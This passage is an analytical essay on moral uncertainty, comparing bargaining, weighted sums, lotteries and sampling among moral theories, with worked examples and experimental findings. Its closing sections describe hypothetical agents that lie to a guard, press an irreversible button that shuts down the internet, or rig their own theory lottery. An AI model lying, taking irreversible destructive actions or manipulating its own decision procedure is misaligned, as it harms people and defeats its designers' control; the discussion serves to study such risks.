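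A third possible fallback, doing nothing, can give an unlikely theory a great deal of influence. Suppose that on a theory with 99% confidence, doing nothing scores 0, one option scores 1,001 and another scores 1,000. On a theory with 1% confidence, only the second option is worth anything. The formula then always selects the second option, because the likely theory scores both options so far above doing nothing. With random dictatorship as the fallback, the second option would have only a 1% chance of being selected. Always selecting it looks fanatical if doing nothing was never a real prospect, although it scores only one point in a thousand lower on the likely theory.

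Bargaining can also answer the objection from stakes. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a fixed sum either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal confidence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory, which rate the four combinations as follows:

| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
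|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny tosses a coin for each choice, the result averages 0 on both theories. If she settles the two choices together, she can follow each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory, which is worth 9 on both.

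In an earlier draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to the best version of a weighted sum. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they say that which is better is an open question.

A club can use almost the same formula. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, study a rule called the Nash lottery. Members rate the options, and the rule selects the lottery that maximises the sum of the logarithms of their expected ratings. Suppose a club has factions of 40, 20 and 40 members, each with its own favourite, which the others rate at 0. The first two factions both rate a compromise at 90 out of 100. Random dictatorship never chooses the compromise. The Nash lottery gives it a 60% chance and gives the third faction's favourite 40%,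 which matches that faction's share of the membership. Heitzig and Simmons prove that in situations of this kind, only the logarithm gives factions power in proportion to their size.

They also propose a method called MaxParC, which builds compromise into the draw. A rating of 13 for an option means "I approve of this if fewer than 13% of members don't." The method draws one ballot and, from the options approved on that ballot, chooses the one with the most approval overall. In the running example, everyone approves of C, so C wins whichever ballot is drawn. In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, average satisfaction was 61% under both methods, compared with 57% under random dictatorship and about 67% under most of the majority-based methods.

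### Dividing the money instead

Sometimes an agent can make influence proportional without drawing at random. Lloyd imagines a donor with 60% confidence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar to its preferred cause is worth five times as much as a dollar to the other. The table gives the expected value of the donations on each theory, with the value of a full budget spent on the less favoured cause set at 100.

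| Method | Share to global health | Health theory | Future theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted combination | 100% | 500 | 100 |
| One draw for everything | 60% chance of 100% | 340 | 260 |
| Proportional division | 60% | 340 | 260 |

If the two theories do share a scale, dividing the money scores only 308, while the weighted combination scores 340. Without a shared scale, the useful comparison is between the draw and division, which are equally good on both theories if both are risk-neutral. Division is better on a risk-averse theory, and the draw is better only on a risk-seeking one. The donor therefore does not need a lottery.

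Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a difficulty for Nash bargaining, because it can rate dividing the money and tossing a weighted coin for all of it as equally good. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. Perhaps these people think each extra dollar to a cause does less good than the last, in which case maximizing a weighted sum can also lead to splitting.

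Using random dictatorship as the fallback also penalises theories that are averse to risk. If the health theory values a share *s* of the budget at √*s*, then on that theory 36% for certain is as good as a 60% chance of everything. Its representative would therefore accept a smaller share to avoid the draw, and the bargain gives global health only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

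Lloyd's solution is to treat each theory as owning a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's confidence in it. The fallback is for each theory's representative to spend its share, but the representatives can also trade. Suppose a donor with equal confidence in two theories has 100 units of money to spend now on D or E, and another 100 to spend later on E or F. On the first theory, a unit is worth 10 if spent on D, 2 on E and 1 on F. On the second, it is worth 1, 2 and 10. If each representative controls half the money both times, the result is worth 750 on each theory. If they trade so that the first theory's representative controls all the money now and the second's controls all of it later, the result is worth 1,100 on each.

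Nash's formula requires von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which some theories lack. Lloyd therefore uses each theory's ranking of the acceptable deals and chooses the deal whose worst rank under any theory is best.

Kaczmarek and colleagues keep Nash's formula but use proportional division as the fallback. In one of their cases, Jane has equal confidence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating anyone is wrong. Giving all her savings to a fertility charity is worth 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, and giving them to a contraception charity reverses those values. Giving them to a malaria charity is worth 3 on both. If she divides her money equally between the first two charities, the donations cancel out. The representatives therefore agree to give everything to the malaria charity.

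The deal changes with Jane's confidence. If she is 70% confident in utilitarianism, proportional division is worth 4 on that theory, so its representative won't accept 3. Nash's formula then gives about a third of the money to fertility and the rest to malaria. A weighted sum that treats these numbers as if they were on a common scale gives everything to fertility.

Ownership also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Suppose someone has 10% confidence that they must give away all their spare money, and 90% confidence in a common-sense theory that permits but doesn't require this. Giving everything away is permissible on both theories. But Kaczmarek and colleagues allow this person to keep 90% of the money, because the common-sense representative gains nothing from a deal. They consider this an advantage, but allowing the person to keep the money violates moral dominance, the principle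 that counted against the sampling rule when a theory permitted both punching and not punching someone.

### Options that the agent can't divide

A donor can avoid a lottery if the money is easy to divide and the causes don't interfere with each other. A career is harder to divide than a budget, since two half-careers usually achieve less than one full career. Other choices are all or nothing, and for these Lloyd and Kaczmarek and colleagues replace shares with a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals the agent's confidence in it. The theories' representatives can make deals before the draw.

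If the agent has several indivisible things to distribute, Lloyd proposes a separate draw for each. Suppose the donor with 60% confidence in the health theory has ten grants of fixed size. Global health gets six on average, and the chance that it gets all ten is only 0.6%, compared with 60% under a single draw. As the grants become smaller and more numerous, the result approaches proportional division.

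In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals, so it is the worst choice on both of the theories the agent considers. The agent has equal confidence in the two theories, one of which values all the animals equally while the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. A draw between the shafts is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, but blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so the representatives agree to block neither and no longer need the draw.

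No such deal is possible in their version of the trolley problem, where an agent can save two strangers by pushing a man, George, in front of a trolley. The agent has 10% confidence in a theory that requires this and 90% in one that forbids it. Neither representative has anything to offer the other, so the lottery gives George a 10% chance of being killed. Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe a version without the lottery, in which the agent takes whichever option would have had the highest chance after any deals. This spares George, but like Newberry and Ord's trick, it leaves the less likely theory with no influence when the two sides can't agree. One of the three authors finds randomising plausible in a case like this, another finds it "wildly unattractive", and they don't choose between the versions.

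## Whether a draw can be better than the best single option

A lottery that gives George a 10% chance of death makes sense only if it is better than leaving him alone. Under expected utility theory, no lottery can be better than the best option it might lead to.

Suppose lottery *L* gives outcome *O*<sub>k</sub> with probability *p*<sub>k</sub>, and lottery *M* gives it with probability *q*<sub>k</sub>. If an agent plays *L* with probability λ and *M* otherwise, the chance of *O*<sub>k</sub> is λ*p*<sub>k</sub> + (1 − λ)*q*<sub>k</sub>, so the expected utility of the mixture is

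$$\sum_k \left(\lambda p_k + (1-\lambda) q_k\right) u(O_k) = \lambda\, EU(L) + (1-\lambda)\, EU(M)$$

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the value of a draw is the average of its options' values, weighted by their probabilities. That average can't be higher than the value of the best option, and it equals that value only if every option with a positive chance ties for best.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use an example about fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* to show that the averaging comes from the axioms. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least. They find a strawberry exactly as good as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, and an apple as good as a 40% chance of a banana and a 60% chance of a coconut. By the Independence axiom, we can replace each fruit with its equivalent lottery. A coin toss between a strawberry and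 an apple is then as good as a 55% chance of a banana and a 45% chance of a coconut, so the person would rather have the strawberry.

In the running example, the sampling rule's lottery is worth 52. Always choosing A would be worth 8 points more, because the sampling agent gives up 20 points in the 40% of cases where it draws P2. Always choosing C would be worth 28 points more.

### Matching the odds

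An agent that only wants to act on the one correct candidate also does worse by sampling than by choosing the candidate it considers most likely. If it has 70% confidence in one candidate and 30% in another, it will be right 58% of the time by sampling and 70% of the time by choosing the more likely one.

Psychologists call this kind of sampling "probability matching". For example, a person might guess the colours of cards drawn from a well-shuffled deck in which 70% of the cards are blue and the rest are red. Always guessing blue gives an average of 70 correct guesses over 100 rounds. Guessing red 30% of the time, perhaps because that seems to reflect the deck better, gives an average of only 58, because each guess of red has a 30% chance of being right.

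With two candidates and confidence *c* in the favourite, matching lowers the chance of being right by (2*c* − 1)(1 − *c*). This loss is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when *c* is 75%, and it is zero when the candidates are equally likely. So matching is always at least a small mistake for an agent that has a favourite and wants to be right, but it is rarely disastrous unless the stakes are high.

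### An option that both theories rate at 99

The figure of 52 depends on a common scale, which defenders of sampling often say doesn't exist. But a draw can be a poor choice even without one. Ecoffet and Lehman give this example, with the options relabelled here:

| Theory | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Theory 2 | 100 | 99 | 0 |

A sampling agent chooses X or Z and never Y. If it has equal confidence in the two theories, its lottery is worth 50 points under each, while Y is worth 99 under each. Y is better than the lottery under both theories whenever the agent's confidence in each is between 1% and 99%. Each comparison between Y and the lottery uses only one theory's units, so this result doesn't require comparing a point under Theory 1 with a point under Theory 2.

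A defender of sampling has two replies. The first is to let the theories bargain before the draw. They would then agree on Y, and the draw would make no difference. The second is that some theories only rank options. If the numbers mean only that Y comes second on both theories, we have no basis for saying that either theory prefers Y to an even chance of its best and worst options. The example is therefore decisive against sampling only when the theories can evaluate lotteries.

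### Diamond's coin

Everything so far assumes that a lottery is only as good as the outcomes it might produce. The economist Peter Diamond challenged this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums. He argued that tossing a fair coin can be better than either of its results.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, present the case with two people, Robbie and Bobbie, who have equally good claims to something that only one of them can have:

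| Option | Heads | Tails | Robbie's chance | Bobbie's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Robbie | Robbie has it | Robbie has it | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Bobbie | Bobbie has it | Bobbie has it | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Bobbie has it | Robbie has it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If it doesn't matter who has the good, all three options are equally good when the coin lands heads, and equally good when it lands tails. It seems to follow that they are equally good overall. Yet many people think the toss is better because it gives both Robbie and Bobbie a chance.

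Bradley and Stefánsson defend this preference by treating chances as valuable in themselves, with each extra bit of chance worth less than the last. If, for example, a chance of *p* is worth √*p* to the person who has it, giving two people a half-chance each is worth about 1.41 in total, while giving one person a certainty and the other nothing is worth 1. They think this attitude is rationally permissible but not required.

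They illustrate a drawback of this attitude with three people. The agent can give the good to the first person for certain, or toss a coin between the other two. The winner of the toss would get slightly less of the good than the first person would, so both possible outcomes of the toss are slightly worse than giving it to the first person. But the toss spreads the chances more evenly, so someone who cares about equal chances may still prefer it if the loss is small enough. This is harder to accept than the case of Robbie and Bobbie, because the agent knowingly chooses a lottery whose every result is worse than an option it could have had for certain.

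*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) contains the best-known version of Diamond's case, in which a parent has one treat and two children. The parent prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the treat to either child. But once the coin has landed, the parent can again either give the treat to one child or toss a coin. If tossing was better before, it seems it should still be better, so the parent should keep tossing and never hand over the treat.

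Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a second toss would undo the fairness of the first. If the parent tosses again only when the first child wins, that child's overall chance falls to a quarter and the other's rises to three quarters. This is a good answer, but it requires the parent to take account of past chances, so an agent that considers only what can still happen has no reason to stop tossing.

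The conflict with expected utility theory is quite general. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, consider someone who would rather have $8 and leave another person $5 than have $7 each. Suppose the same two options now apply only if a coin lands heads, and tails gives the chooser $1,000 and the other person nothing. The chooser may then prefer $7 each for heads, to make up for the unfairness of tails. Independence rules out this switch, because tails gives the same result either way.

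One way to allow for such preferences is to judge fairness by each person's expected income. But this treats a coin flip that gives both people $1 or both nothing as no fairer than one that gives $1 to only one of them, since each person's expected income is 50 cents in both cases. Many people would also care about the difference between these two coin flips.

### Why the coin is appealing

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that an arbitrator dividing goods between people should never strictly prefer a coin toss. Under his central axiom, "no benefit of randomization", an option that is among the best when lotteries are unavailable must still be among the best when they become available.

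Nash's bargaining formula violates this axiom. Suppose one option is worth 1 to one person and 0.5 to another, a second option is worth 0.5 and 1 to them, and the fallback is worth 0 to both. The product of their utilities is 0.5 for either option. A coin toss between the options is worth 0.75 to each person, which raises the product to about 0.56, so the formula selects the toss over either option. An agent that uses this formula to settle disagreements between moral theories will therefore sometimes strictly prefer a lottery to every option in it, which no agent with a fixed utility function can do.

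Peitler proves that his axiom, together with several more familiar ones, leads to a different rule, which rescales each person's utilities so that the fallback is worth 0 and their best option 1, then maximises the sum. In the example, the sum is 1.5 for each option and for the coin toss, so the arbitrator may toss a coin, but doing so is no better than choosing either option outright.

He offers three explanations of why the coin still seems better in Diamond's case. First, people may care about how a decision is made. Losing a public toss may hurt less than being passed over, and winning one may feel better than being the arbitrator's favourite. If so, the public toss produces better outcomes, and an arbitrator with a fixed utility function can prefer it. Second, a coin is the obvious way to break a tie, but that doesn't make tossing it better than simply choosing one of the tied options.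 Third, a coin prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but a theory of what an unbiased arbitrator should do can ignore that danger.

To set aside the value of the procedure, Peitler suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. Bradley and Stefánsson would presumably still prefer the toss, since they think a chance can benefit people even if they lose. But it is hard to say what Bobbie gained from a toss he lost and never heard about. The secret toss still seems less arbitrary than picking Robbie for no reason, but this could be because it is a good way to break a tie.

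Diamond's objection gives little support to sampling among moral theories, because a theory has no feelings about whether it got a chance. Bias is a more serious concern, because someone who enjoys meat may talk themselves into the theory that permits eating it. A draw would limit the effect of that bias, but the same person also sets the weights, so the bias could affect those too.

### Choosing without probabilities

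The linearity argument also assumes that the agent has probabilities to average with, but some agents don't trust any they could give. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret for such cases. An option's regret under a candidate is how much worse it is, by that candidate's measure, than the best available option. The agent picks the option or lottery whose maximum regret across the candidates is smallest.

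Suppose only A and B are available in the running example. Choosing A gives a regret of 0 if P1 is correct and 100 if P2 is correct, and choosing B gives the reverse. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected regret of 50 whichever candidate is correct, so the maximum expected regret is half what it is for either option alone.

More generally, let P1 prefer A by *a* points and P2 prefer B by *b* points. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, its expected regret is (1 − *p*)*a* under P1 and *pb* under P2. The maximum is smallest when the two are equal:

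$$(1-p)\,a = p\,b, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If *a* is 100 and *b* is 50, the agent chooses A two thirds of the time and has an expected regret of about 33 either way. The maximum regret is 50 if it always chooses A and 100 if it always chooses B.

This is a strict gain from randomising, but it only weakly supports the sampling rule. The odds depend on the stakes, not on the agent's confidence, so an agent that is 90% sure of P1 would still toss a fair coin when *a* and *b* are equal. Comparing *a* with *b* also requires a common scale. If C is available, its regret is 20 under both candidates, so an agent using minimax regret would choose C without a draw.

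The gain also exists only before the draw. Once the coin has selected A, the possible regret is 100 again. There is no gain either if the agent has probabilities it trusts. With 60% confidence in P1, always choosing A has an expected regret of 40, compared with 50 for the coin.

Minimax regret concerns the size of a possible loss, not the emotion of regret. *Atsitiktiniai sprendimai kaip racionalūs sprendimai* ("Random decisions as rational decisions"), an article in *Problemos*, defends random choice because it can reduce the regret people feel afterwards, and argues that it is the only rational strategy in some symmetrical dilemmas. If a draw does reduce regret, the relief is part of the outcome, like the pleasure of winning a public toss, and a fixed utility function can include it.

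Ambiguity aversion is a related reason to randomise. An ambiguous bet is one whose chances are unknown, and Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people avoid such bets. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and you win a prize if you correctly name the colour of the next ball. If a share *r* of the balls are red, naming red wins with probability *r*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If you toss a coin to decide which colour to name, your chance is

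$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-r) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever *r* is. Someone who judges each bet by its worst possible chance will strictly prefer the coin. In the same way, an agent with no idea how likely P1 is could value A at anything from 0 to 100, while a toss between A and B is worth 50 for certain. C is again better than the toss, since it is worth 80 for certain.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend ambiguity aversion in the same way as Diamond's coin, through the diminishing value of chances. They accept the odd consequence that you would rather not learn how the coin landed before placing your bet. If you learned that it had landed heads, you would be back to naming red with an unknown chance of winning. They reply that anyone with this attitude to chances should expect to avoid such information, so calling the avoidance irrational assumes that the attitude is irrational. That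 may be so, but an agent still has a practical problem if it benefits from its coin only until it learns the result.

### Opponents and poor memory

The clearest gains from randomising come when someone else can predict the agent's choice. Suppose a courier can take either of two roads, and a robber waits on the road he expects the courier to take. A delivery is worth 100 and a robbery 0. If the robber can predict everything except a coin toss, choosing either road outright is worth 0, while tossing a coin to choose has an expected value of 50.

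Linearity still holds here. The argument assumes that an option is worth the same whether the agent picks it for certain or by chance, and the robber makes this false. As with the goalkeeper, the best odds depend on the payoffs, not confidence. If a delivery by the north road is worth 100 and one by the slower south road is worth 50, the courier should take the north road only a third of the time, because the robber would wait there if the courier took it more often. The expected value is then about 33 wherever the robber waits.

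The distortion bounds that favour lotteries over deterministic voting procedures rest on similar reasoning, since they assume the worst possible utilities for each procedure.

An agent may also benefit from randomising because its memory is limited. According to Icard (2021), in *Why Be Random?*, a persuasive Bayesian argument justifies random choice essentially only for breaking ties, but there is a deep connection between randomisation and memory limits. A standard example is a driver who should take the second exit but can't remember whether the first has already gone by. Suppose the first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and missing both 1. Always exiting is worth 0 and never exiting is worth 1. If the driver leaves at each exit with probability 1/3, the expected value is

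$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

Drawing separately at each exit can do better than either fixed policy. A single coin toss at home to choose between the two policies could never be worth more than 1, because its expected payoff is an average of theirs. A driver with a good memory wouldn't need to draw at random. Random choices can also help an agent gather information, which benefits later decisions but not the current one.

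### People who randomise on purpose

Economists have found that many people randomise even when there is no opponent and nothing to learn. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015; published in a journal in 2017) reports an experiment in which 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between pairs of lotteries. In one part, each question came up several times, far apart and without warning. In another, the experimenters told the students that they would face each question three times in a row. The experimenters paid each student for only one randomly selected round from these two parts.

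When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repetitions were in a row. Nearly all of these changes were on "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better, such as a choice between a lottery that paid 16 or 94 tokens with equal probability and one that paid 38 tokens three quarters of the time and 77 otherwise. When asked why, most of the students who had changed their answers said they had done so deliberately, typically mentioning hedging or diversification.

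The students could also sometimes pay one token, worth five cents, to have a computer toss a coin between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. This is the most direct evidence of a wish to randomise. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that someone who draws a new utility function for each answer might change their answer when asked the same question three times in a row. But that person would never pay for the coin toss, because under any utility function they drew, one of the lotteries would be at least as good as a free toss.

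Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, review experiments by several groups, which let people randomise in different ways:

| Choice | Way of randomising | Share who randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Between lotteries, asked twice | Giving different answers | 28% |
| Same study, with a coin available | Free coin toss | 53% |
| Between lotteries | Any mixture | 95% at least once |
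| €7.50 for oneself or €5 each for two people | Coin toss | about a third |
| Money or a mug for oneself | Coin toss | 6% |
| A bet with known chances or an ambiguous one | Even gamble between them | about half |

The wording of the random option seems to matter, since people picked it less than 10% of the time when one experiment labelled it "I am not sure what to choose". There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory, from a German university admissions system that asked applicants for several rankings of universities and used one of them at random. 14% of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even though they had no strategic reason to do so.

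People sometimes randomise even when they are not close to indifferent. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), participants chose between a fixed sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing. On average, they wanted to randomise for every fixed sum from $5.30 to $12. An expected utility maximiser would be indifferent at only one sum and have a strict preference at all the others.

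It is less clear why people do this. Adeney argues in *Motivating Mixtures* that the earlier experiments couldn't distinguish between the main explanations, and reports a new experiment designed to do so. Most of the mixing fitted a model in which choices vary at random. Only a small share fitted a preference for mixtures or an inability to compare the options. If this is right, much of the randomising that looks deliberate is just random variation in people's choices.

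Even if people randomise on purpose, they may not be right to. Any strict preference for a mixture violates expected utility theory, and the students who changed their answers were also more likely to make choices like those in Allais's case. One could take this as evidence against the theory or against the students. But the students usually explained their choices as hedging, which doesn't work here as it does with investments. Someone who owns two shares can offset a loss on one with a gain on the other. A student who picks one lottery twice and the other once will still play only one of them, and is twice as likely to play the first.

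The experiments also give little support to weighting a draw by confidence. The closest result in the 2022 review is that the odds people choose are related to their stated confidence in their decision. But these people were choosing between prizes, not between moral theories or guesses at what someone else wants.

Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked whether randomising is a stable trait. They included probability-matching tasks, in which mixing is clearly a mistake. Participants made each choice 20 times, and one of the 20 counted. Those who mixed in one kind of task tended to mix in the others. In another version, participants learned after each choice whether it was the one that counted, and stopped once it was. Participants in this version mixed significantly less in the probability-matching tasks, but not in the others.

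## Drawing once or drawing again

An agent that follows the sampling rule also has to decide how long each draw lasts. It can draw a candidate preference for every act, for every decision, or only once. The LessWrong post *sortition model of moral uncertainty* suggests drawing again whenever the agent's confidence changes, or at fixed intervals such as every day.

Drawing again before every act is the hardest schedule to defend, because most plans take several acts. In Ecoffet and Lehman's guard problem, the program has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Suppose it has equal confidence in the two theories. If it draws once for the whole plan, it either lies and pushes or does neither. If it draws before each act, a quarter of the time it lies and then doesn't push, which is worse than doing nothing on one theory and no better on the other.

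Drawing again is more harmful when plans are longer. Suppose a student has equal confidence in two candidate preferences, each favouring a different three-year course, and an unfinished course is worth nothing. If the student draws again each year, all three draws agree only 25% of the time, and otherwise the student has no degree after three years. A draw should therefore last at least as long as the plan it selects. It is less clear whether it should last longer.

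### Ten points against one

Suppose an agent has equal confidence in P1 and P2 and faces two decisions. In the first, it can gain 10 points for P1 or 1 point for P2. In the second, it can gain 10 points for P2 or 1 point for P1.

| First draw | Second draw | Points for P1 | Points for P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P1 | 11 | 0 |
| P1 | P2 | 10 | 10 |
| P2 | P1 | 1 | 1 |
| P2 | P2 | 0 | 11 |

If the agent draws separately for each decision, all four rows are equally likely. A quarter of the time, it ends up with 1 point for each candidate when it could have had 10 for each.

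A single draw for both decisions leaves only the first and last rows. This rules out (1, 1), but also (10, 10). Each candidate still gets 5.5 points on average, as with separate draws. But the single draw is riskier, because it leaves each candidate with nothing half the time instead of a quarter of the time. If the points were sums of money and both candidates were risk-averse, both would prefer separate draws, even with the chance of (1, 1).

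The agent does much better if it follows each candidate on the decision that matters more by that candidate's ratings, which gives (10, 10) for certain. As when Jenny settled her choices about killing and charity together, this requires no common scale, because the agent compares the two decisions only within each candidate's ratings.

### Narrow decisions and one decision about everything

An agent can only make this exchange if it considers the two decisions together. Newberry and Ord describe this problem for their moral parliament. If the parliament takes one narrow decision at a time, a theory's number of delegates stays the same however much the decision matters under that theory. Its delegates can't concede an early decision in return for a later one that matters more to them. The parliament can then choose a sequence of actions that is worse, according to every theory, than another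 available sequence.

The problem shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together, and it disappears if the parliament settles every choice the agent will ever face in one session. But such a session is impossible in practice, because even 30 yes-or-no decisions can combine in more than a billion ways, and most of the decisions in a life can't be listed in advance.

Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense, and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly clear. This is workable, but it doesn't solve the problem when related decisions come years apart. A budget of votes that carries over, as in Nash voting, helps a little.

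They see the dilemma as closely tied to the parliament's resistance to fanaticism. A theory gets no extra delegates for implying higher stakes, which limits the influence of extreme theories but also hides the information that would show when to concede. They acknowledge that such problems push people towards maximising a weighted sum.

### A plan that every theory thinks worse

Considering a whole sequence in advance may still not be enough if the agent's confidence will change along the way. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses this to argue against following the most likely theory, an approach Gustafsson had earlier defended with a co-author.

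Suppose an agent has equal confidence in two moral theories. It is about to read a new argument that will support one of them, with an equal chance of either, and raise its confidence in that theory to 60%. It will then have to go "up" or "down", and what these options are worth depends on the news:

| News | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Supports Theory 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
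| Supports Theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Supports Theory 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

An agent that follows the most likely theory goes up whatever the news is. If Theory 1 is correct, the news supports it 60% of the time, so on that theory the agent's plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, the plan is also worth 3.4 on Theory 2. Always going down is worth 4 on both. So before it reads the argument, the agent can see that its plan is worse than always going down, whichever theory is correct. Each comparison uses only one theory's units.

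The same thing happens if the agent chooses the option most likely to be right, uses the Borda count, or equalises the range or variance of the theories' scores on the current menu. With two options and two theories that disagree, all these methods pick the option favoured by the theory in which the agent has more confidence.

Gustafsson also gives a general argument. Without comparisons between theories, all we can say about a choice like this is that two theories disagree and one is slightly more likely, so it is hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow the more likely one. A sampling agent does something else, so this argument doesn't quite cover it. But we can test sampling on the same case. Let ε be the change in confidence, here 0.1, and suppose the agent goes up with probability *s* after either piece of news. On each theory, its plan is then worth

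$$s\,(3 + 4\varepsilon) + (1-s) \times 4 = 4 - s\,(1 - 4\varepsilon)$$

If ε is below 1/4, any chance of going up makes the plan worse on both theories. An agent that draws after reading the argument goes up 60% of the time, which is worth 3.64. One that draws before reading it, and keeps to that draw, goes up half the time, which is worth 3.7. Both do better than an agent that follows the most likely theory, but worse than one that simply goes down.

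It is odd that the agent's options depend on which theory the new argument supports. Gustafsson therefore gives a second version in which chance decides what the agent faces after the news. It always has an option worth 6 on both theories. The alternative is worth 7 on Theory 1 and 1 on Theory 2, or the reverse, with equal probability. In this version, sampling does worse than following the most likely theory:

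| Method | Value on each theory, first version | Value on each theory, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most likely theory | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Draw after the news | 3.64 | 5.06 |
| Draw once, before the news | 3.7 | 5 |
| Always take the option worth the same on both | 4 | 6 |

One reply is that the agent should adopt a plan at the start and stick to it. At that point, neither theory recommends going up in both cases. Gustafsson objects that the agent would have to ignore the new moral evidence, and that planning at the start has no more authority than planning later. Regardless of these objections, the reply fails for a sampling agent, because drawing once and keeping the result is already sticking to a plan. Bargaining between the theories at the start would result in a deal to go down. But the agent would then have to enforce the deal after the new evidence arrives, when breaking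 it would be better according to the theory with more support.

A weighted sum avoids the problem if the agent never changes the exchange rate between the theories' units, even if that rate is arbitrary. At one to one, the agent in the first version always goes down. If a point on Theory 2 counts for only a tenth of a point on Theory 1, the agent goes up only when the news supports Theory 1. That plan is worth 4.6 on Theory 1 and 2.8 on Theory 2. It does poorly on Theory 2, but always going down would not do better on both theories.

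Gustafsson doubts that a non-arbitrary exchange rate exists. Even if all theories shared one universal scale, the usual arguments for utilitarianism would give no reason to prefer it to a version with every value doubled, so the agent's confidence in each version would be arbitrary instead. Gustafsson tentatively concludes that an arbitrary weighted sum may still be the best approach. This is awkward for defenders of sampling, since avoiding arbitrary exchange rates was one of the main reasons to draw.

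### The doomsday button

Ecoffet and Lehman raise a different objection to repeated draws. Suppose an agent can always press a button that would shut down the entire internet forever. Theories with 99.9% of its confidence regard this as terrible, but a theory that is hostile to all technology, with the remaining 0.1%, favours it. If the agent draws a theory at every step, the chance that it has pressed the button after *n* draws is

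$$1 - 0.999^n$$

The probability that the agent has pressed the button is 9.5% after 100 draws and 63% after 1,000. An agent that draws once a second will more likely than not press it within twelve minutes.

Their table of scores gives the third theory a 0 for every action, although its caption says that the theory favours the button. The example works only if the caption is right. If the theory were indifferent, an agent that breaks ties by drawing again would move on to a theory that opposes the button, and would never press it.

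The objection undermines the main argument for sampling, that each theory's influence matches the agent's confidence in it. The third theory has a 0.1% chance of being chosen in each draw, which does match the agent's confidence. But pressing the button is irreversible, so drawing that theory once is enough to determine the final result, and the chance of that happening over 1,000 draws is 63%.

The obvious reply is to draw only once, choosing a policy for the agent's whole life before it acts, so that the total chance of disaster is 0.1%. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice, for two reasons. Many teams might deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and 1,000 agents that each draw once are as dangerous as one agent that draws 1,000 times. Designers and societies also change their views, and each revision of the agent's confidence seems to require another draw.

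The agent can partly solve the second difficulty by keeping the random number it drew instead of the theory that number selected. Suppose it draws a number between 0 and 1 and assigns the top of that range to the third theory. With 0.1% confidence in the theory, it presses the button if the number is above 0.999. If its confidence later rises to 0.3%, it checks the same number against 0.997. The chance that it ever presses the button equals the highest confidence it reaches in the theory, so the chances don't accumulate however often its confidence changes.

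Separate teams could use the same method by sharing one random number and agreeing on the order of the theories. Then either every agent whose confidence was high enough would press the button or none would. But the scheme doesn't protect anyone from a team that prefers to make its own draw, so the first difficulty remains.

If the agent draws repeatedly, each theory it draws also gives it a reason to interfere with later draws. A commenter on *sortition model of moral uncertainty* pointed out that on a day when the agent draws Kantian ethics, changing the lottery to favour Kantian ethics will seem like a good idea. If the agent can't change the lottery, it may sign contracts that commit it to acting like a Kantian on other days.

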